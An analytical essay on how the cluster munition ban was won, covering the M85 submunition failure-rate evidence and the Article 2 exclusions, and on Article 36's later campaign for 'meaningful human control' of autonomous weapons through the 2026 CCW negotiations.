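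According to Riordan's note for the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law, some participants disliked the phrase "unacceptable harm" because it suggested that any harm to civilians could be acceptable. Governments that wanted to separate acceptable cluster munitions from unacceptable ones could also cite the phrase in support. The Core Group removed it from the definition in the draft for the Vienna conference that December, so the definition now started from cluster munitions as a whole category.

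Borrie (2008) reports in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland insisted that some cluster munitions did no unacceptable harm. Because the Red Cross had criticised the weapons as inaccurate and unreliable, these governments proposed accuracy and reliability as the tests of an acceptable one. The Red Cross objected sharply that it had been describing the vast majority of existing cluster munitions, all of which should be banned, and not offering criteria for excluding some from the ban.

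The draft had three spaces for exclusions. By the end of the conference, Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the discussions on the definition, had filled two of them with munitions that do not scatter explosives. That left only paragraph 2(c) for all the explosive weapons that governments still wanted to exclude from the ban. Delegates had proposed excluding reliable submunitions, weapons that carried only a few submunitions, and weapons with sensors, but none of these proposals had wide support.

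### The M85

The M85 was the strongest candidate for an exclusion based on reliability. Israel Military Industries had designed it to fix the high failure rates of older American submunitions, and governments widely regarded it as the best available. Many governments that stockpiled it claimed a failure rate below 1 percent. If it did not meet that standard in war, other submunitions of its type were unlikely to.

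King, Dullum and Østern tested the claim in *M85* (2007). Colin King was a former British army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. Moyes also edited this report, and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for it. Norway was already committed to a ban, so the report's methods deserve a close look.

The M85 submunition has two ways of exploding. As it falls, its ribbon and spin arm the fuze by letting a small slide move into place, which also lights a slow-burning charge. On impact, a striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, the burning charge should set the detonator off a few seconds later. But the backup uses the same detonator and works only if the slide has moved all the way across. If the ribbon tears off, or the fuze bends as the submunition leaves the shell, both mechanisms fail.

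Tests rarely revealed this because testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works and the self-destruct device goes largely untested. Norway had its own reasons for testing. According to an annex to *M85*, Norway owned 53,000 submunition-filled artillery shells, 40 percent of its artillery ammunition, and had believed for years that the failure rate was below 1 percent. Norwegian tests, and later British ones, found a higher failure rate for the M85.

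The researchers studied how the M85 had performed in war in Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. Israel had also used an almost identical submunition with no self-destruct device, so the researchers photographed what they found to confirm the type. They confirmed the M85 at 19 sites and studied six in detail. At three of them, they found enough empty shells and other debris to work out how many submunitions had fallen.

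| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The three rates are based on only eight shells, and one of those rates on a single shell. The researchers could study only strikes that someone had reported, and people reported them because of the unexploded submunitions, so any strike that left none would be missing. At another site, a demining organisation made a rough estimate of 1.5 to 3 percent, though it expected to find more with a proper search. King and colleagues did not offer their figure of about 10 percent as an average for all the M85s fired in Lebanon.

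In other respects, the study's methods and conditions favoured the weapon. It excluded shells that had failed to open properly. If they had been included, the failure rate at CBU 601 Alpha would have been 25 percent. The ground was also mostly hard, and the professional Israeli crews were not under artillery fire. The evidence was good enough to show that the best submunition of its type could fail about ten times as often as its users claimed, which was all the researchers needed to show. The governments that relied on the 1 percent figure had no combat data to counter this evidence.

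Some defenders of the M85 cited a much lower number, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent. This rate counted only duds (unexploded submunitions) that had fully armed, on the theory that the others were harmless. Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds from the test firings into cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading* reports that 19.4 percent of the M85s and 35 percent of a German type exploded, and that the tests destroyed 32 mixers. A cement mixer is rougher than most people would be with a strange object, so these percentages don't measure the risk to a farmer who finds a dud, but they show that an unarmed submunition can still explode.

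Even a true failure rate of 1 percent would leave many duds if an army fired submunitions in large numbers. Of the 248,056 submunitions that American aircraft dropped on Afghanistan, about 2,480 would have been duds at a 1 percent failure rate, about 12,400 at 5 percent, and about 24,800 at the 10 percent found in Lebanon.

Borrie says the M85 report made a strong impression when it was presented in Vienna. He sympathised with the campaign, but the final treaty supports his account, because it exempts no weapon for a low failure rate or for self-destruct devices alone. The argument about reliability returned in 2024, when Lithuania cited "significant advancements" in the technology as it announced its withdrawal from the convention. Norwegian People's Aid replied by reissuing the M85 report unchanged, and wrote in its *Notice of Re-release* (2025) that no new cluster munition on the market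 or in development altered the report's main conclusions.

### Article 2 and the weapons it leaves out

Article 2 of the convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to scatter or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition applies regardless of the munition's age, reliability or means of delivery. The article excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (material that confuses radar), those made only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. The convention also excludes mines because other treaties cover them.

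MacKay's remaining space, paragraph 2(c), became an exclusion for weapons designed "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". To qualify, a weapon must pass all five of these tests:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
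- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inert if it does not explode.

The M85 fails at least four of these tests. The shells used in Lebanon carried 49 submunitions, each of which weighed 292 grams, could not detect anything, and used a burning charge instead of an electronic device to self-destruct. The tests also address harm during an attack, which a limit on failure rates would not have covered. A shell that scattered only two submunitions would still be banned if they fell at random.

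Most of the weapons that pass are sensor-fuzed weapons, which are artillery shells and bombs whose few submunitions scan for armoured vehicles as they descend. Several American allies in the Oslo Process owned such weapons or hoped to buy them, and wanted to make sure the treaty would not cover them. Rosert argued that calling the treaty a categorical ban was therefore circular. She suggested that governments had decided which weapons they wanted to keep and then defined the category to exclude them.

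Rappert and Moyes conceded that the exclusion served the military and economic interests of certain states and may have decided whether those states signed. But they replied that every definition has to draw a line somewhere, and that the treaty could have banned exactly the same weapons by dividing cluster munitions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Because it did not, no government can say it owns a legal cluster munition, which strengthens the stigma. They added that, as far as they knew, the treaty banned every cluster munition with a documented record of harming civilians.

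The point about stigma is convincing, but the point about documented harm is weaker, because there was little evidence that sensor-fuzed weapons either harmed civilians or spared them. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, acknowledged that there was little data on the harm these weapons did to civilians. Landmine Action, Handicap International and the Australian charity Austcare had called for technical information so that they could judge the risk. If the burden of proof had been entirely on the governments, they would have had to provide that information before getting their exclusion. *Out of Balance* had criticised Britain for treating a lack of evidence about harm as reassuring, and the defence of paragraph 2(c) comes close to doing the same.

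The burden of proof shifted for the weapons that armies had been using. Their owners had to make a case for them and failed, and Britain lost the M85 shell it had hoped to keep when it went to Dublin. The shift was only partial for sensor-fuzed weapons. Governments had to accept strict design limits, but they did not have to show how the weapons perform in war. Article 2 does not require them to publish test results or to review a permitted weapon after its first use, and the convention does not define "indiscriminate area effects" or "single target object". A cautious reader could treat the five tests as a minimum, so that a weapon that passed them but still scattered explosions indiscriminately would be banned, while a government that wanted to keep the weapon would argue that passing was enough.

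Campaigners have taken different views of sensor-fuzed weapons. In a paper published in February 2008, three months before the Dublin conference, Austcare and Handicap International asked whether these weapons were "an unproven technology". In its 2025 notice, Norwegian People's Aid included them among the alternatives it recommended to governments considering a return to cluster munitions. The notice gives no figures for how the weapons have performed.

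## What Article 36 applied to autonomous weapons

Nash and Moyes founded Article 36 in 2011, three years after governments adopted the cluster munition convention in Dublin. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, Nash said they had wanted to take on other weapons but found no organisation that would let them work on "any weapons issue that needed attention", so they started one. Autonomous weapons were only part of its work. In 2014 Nash worked mostly on the bombing and shelling of towns, and he also helped steer the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

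Article 36 kept some people and backers from the cluster munitions campaign. Moyes had co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, and Laura Boillot, who is now a director of Article 36 with him, once ran it. Article 36's listed funders include Austria, Ireland, Norway and the Holy See, four of the seven members of the Core Group. It has also taken money from the British government and from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though it describes its work as independent of its funders.

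### The weapons review rule

The organisation takes its name from an article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. The article obliges states to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. A 2012 article on civil society by Rappert and colleagues, including Moyes and Nash, found that few states seemed to do so. Seven had formal reviews with publicly available details, and one, the United States, was not a party to the protocol. Nobody supervises the reviews, and states need not publish them.

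The reviews that did take place were often narrow. Some states checked little more than whether a treaty already banned that category of weapon. Others considered only a weapon's normal use, or left the judgement to military lawyers. Most never reviewed a weapon again after soldiers had used it in battle. The four authors knew of "few if any" cases in which a state had found a problem through a review and then proposed an international rule.

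They also doubted that better reviews would be enough. When reviewers weigh a new weapon's military gain against its harm, its makers can assert the gain confidently, while nobody yet has evidence of long-term harm. They borrowed a dilemma from David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology: a government can easily restrict a technology at the start, when it has little reason to, but by the time the harm is plain, money and careers depend on it.

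Rappert and colleagues suggested treating weapons more like medicines. A government would test a weapon before deploying it, publish its evidence and criteria, and monitor the effects afterwards. The idea had a British precedent. After the widespread use of CS gas in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a government committee concluded that officials approving such chemicals should regard them as closer to drugs than to weapons. The analogy is weakest on enforcement, because a regulator can refuse a drug company's product, whereas a state reviews its own weapons. Rappert and colleagues thought an international body to scrutinise new weapons was politically implausible.

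### The method on paper

Moyes and Nash wrote *Global Coalitions* (2011), an introduction to working in international partnerships between non-governmental organisations. The 2012 article cites it in support of coalitions whose members share resources and coordinate research and lobbying under one name, which can get diplomats to listen to people they seldom meet. Nash told UNA-UK that such coalitions take "hard work and patience", and that a mixture of organisations, cultures and languages is an asset. Members can work together even if some hold that existing law already forbids a weapon while others want a new rule.

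The article divides the work of civil society into five roles:

- gathering information, by collecting evidence in the field or getting it out of governments;
- analysing, which means judging how serious a problem is, what causes it and what to do about it;
- framing, which sets out what is wrong with a weapon and where governments should deal with it;
- redefining, or changing the terms on which governments judge weapons in general;
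- communicating the case, and representing the people whom the weapons affect.

Rappert and colleagues acknowledged the limits of each approach. They thought analysis was most useful when it addressed a choice already in front of governments, as the M85 report had. They classed the shift in the burden of proof as redefining, but added that many participants in the Oslo Process may not have noticed it, so it might not influence later negotiations. On representation, they warned that campaigners can use victims as figureheads without giving them any authority.

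Their first description of the problem with autonomous weapons was tentative. They warned that such weapons would be prone to killing the wrong people because sensors and algorithms would decide when to attack. The weapons might also leave no human accountable and might "offend against an assumption of human control over lethal decisions". Campaigners against cluster munitions could cite both how the weapon worked and its record in Laos, Kosovo and Iraq, but autonomous weapons had no such record in 2012. The objection about human control, however, would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. A manufacturer therefore cannot answer it with a better product, and the same is true of McGrath's argument about the area a cluster munition strikes.

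### Meaningful human control

Article 36 turned that last objection into its main demand. British ministers had said that people would always control the country's weapons. In an April 2013 paper, Article 36 asked them to explain what such control involved and to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Article 36 was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which non-governmental organisations launched in London that month. Moyes later coordinated the campaign, until 2024.

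By early 2015 Article 36 was defining the phrase as "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". The most important words are "each individual attack", because without them a government could argue that a general who sends a machine out to hunt targets for a month has exercised control by deciding to send it.

The phrase spread quickly. Governments first met in the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. According to Nash, delegates and the chair's report mentioned meaningful human control many times. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised it, and UNIDIR analysed it. In early 2015 more than 4,000 people, including many AI specialists, signed an open letter on AI research, and an attached list of research priorities mentioned the need to work out what the phrase should mean. The signatures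 are weak evidence of support for Article 36's position because the letter was about AI in general.

Heather Roff, an American scholar of the ethics of war, and Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the CCW's meetings. They started from two cases they expected most people to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer signals, without understanding why. To rule out both, they called for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. They also wanted its user to have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the system and the surroundings, and to be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result.

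Critics have complained that "meaningful" is too vague for a legal rule. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive, but this is hardly more exact and lets each military decide what is appropriate. Moyes replied in 2016 that a broad word was useful at that stage because it made governments discuss what kind of control they thought necessary, and that other adjectives might work just as well. Article 36 had also called on governments to explain how they ensured control over the weapons they already had, which put some of the burden of proof on them.

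The defence is reasonable for the opening of a debate. "Unacceptable harm" was just as loose a term in 2007, but governments in the Oslo Process had a deadline for defining it. There was no such deadline for meaningful human control. Article 36 now calls the concept "central to international discussions", which is a fair description of the debate. By 2025, however, the CCW's draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the American wording.

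### Banning some weapons and controlling the rest

In early 2015 Article 36 wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies deployed them. Its *Autonomous Weapons* now calls for a treaty that prohibits "fundamentally unacceptable" systems and ensures meaningful human control over all the others. Stop Killer Robots had made a similar shift by 2019, when its outline for a treaty combined prohibitions with a general duty to keep humans in control. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest.

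Campaigners in the Oslo Process had refused to divide cluster munitions in this way. A two-part treaty on autonomous weapons has the weakness they feared, because a government can claim that its system is one of the controllable ones, and outsiders would find that hard to check. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, but the quality of a soldier's control depends on software, training and the time available to decide.

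The change was smaller than it looks, though. In 2015 Article 36 already wanted human control over every use of weapons and a ban on weapons that did not allow it, so "fully autonomous" described any weapon that failed that test. The newer version spells out the duties for systems that are not banned. A government whose system falls outside the ban would still have to keep a person in control of each attack. By contrast, if the cluster munition definition had exempted weapons with a low failure rate, it would have placed no further duty on their owners. Article 36 has therefore kept part of the burden on users, but it has given up the simplest feature of the cluster munition treaty, which is that no member can claim to own a legal cluster munition.

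Elvira Rosert, who had challenged Rappert and Moyes over the cluster munition treaty in 2009, published a critique of Stop Killer Robots with another political scientist, Frank Sauer, in 2021. They argued that the campaign was reusing a template from earlier bans that did not fit autonomous weapons. One of their main points was that autonomy is a function engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, rather than a clear class of weapon like landmines or cluster munitions. They also thought it risky to argue that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because machines may improve. They recommended asking for a positive duty to keep humans in control and resting the case more on human dignity.

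Campaigners have in effect accepted much of this. Their central demand is now a general duty of control, and Article 36 describes its purpose as preserving "human control and human dignity". Rosert and Sauer were not solely responsible for this change, because Article 36 had been asking for human control since 2013 and the campaign's 2019 outline came before their article. Their criticism was strongest against the slogan of a ban on killer robots, which suggested that the ban would cover a recognisable object.

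Evidence is harder to gather for autonomous weapons than it was for cluster munitions. Rappert and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that data on landmines and cluster munitions became effective only after armies had used them widely and harmed many civilians. They asked what kind of information could serve the same purpose for a new technology, and gave sensor-fuzed weapons as an example, but did not mention a connection to autonomous weapons. Campaigners now say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but armies have not deployed such drones widely. King and his colleagues could identify an M85 in a Lebanese field and count the empty shells around it, but the wreck of a drone may not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

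Military interest in autonomous weapons is also greater than it was in cluster munitions. Some armies were already losing interest in their older cluster munitions when the Oslo Process began, whereas the leading military powers are still developing autonomous weapons and want to continue without restrictions. A treaty without these powers would leave out the states most likely to have the weapons, as the cluster munitions treaty did. But many of the other governments now have to decide whether to give up weapons they may soon want, before they can know how useful those weapons will be.

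### The choice of forum

Article 36's founders had little faith in the CCW. They and their co-authors wrote in 2012 that its consensus rule would probably "severely limit" any new prohibition, and they hoped that public argument would eventually lead to another forum. In 2014 Nash told UNA-UK that states should always be able to vote when talks were deadlocked. But he found the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons "encouragingly substantive", and the campaign kept working within the CCW.

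In other fields the organisation acted on its founders' doubts. Article 36 says it developed the argument that a treaty banning nuclear weapons did not need the nuclear-armed states, and from 2013 it convened discussions in which diplomats planned such a treaty. Governments adopted one by vote in 2017. In 2022 they adopted a political declaration on explosive weapons in towns, after Article 36 led the coalition of non-governmental organisations in the campaign for it. Governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, however, kept trying to get one in Geneva.

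In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and developed a draft called the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later more than 70 countries supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

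Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Four of them had belonged to the Core Group, and Belgium had been the first country to ban cluster munitions. By the middle of the conference week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

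Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, and then Russia and the United States weakened the proposal step by step. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the changes in wording, but Magnus Løvold works for the advocacy group Lex International and campaigns for a treaty.

| Stage | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
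| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

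States adopted the last version, with 2028 as the target. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu also called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

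The mandate is better than the one the CCW gave on cluster munitions in 2006, so states may find it harder to leave the forum. The CCW plainly failed in 2006, and Norway immediately called its own conference. In 2026 a cautious government can say that the CCW is drafting something and deserves two more years, even though Russia or the United States could still block the result in 2028. Løvold argues that states serious about the issue must now work outside the CCW, but he names no government that has offered to lead them.

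The UN General Assembly is one alternative. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and held consultations in New York in May 2025. Its resolutions do not bind states, but no single state can veto them, and the Assembly used one to start negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. Support there is wider than in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a majority large enough to open negotiations if those states wanted to. Voting for a resolution is much easier for them than joining a treaty that the main military powers reject.
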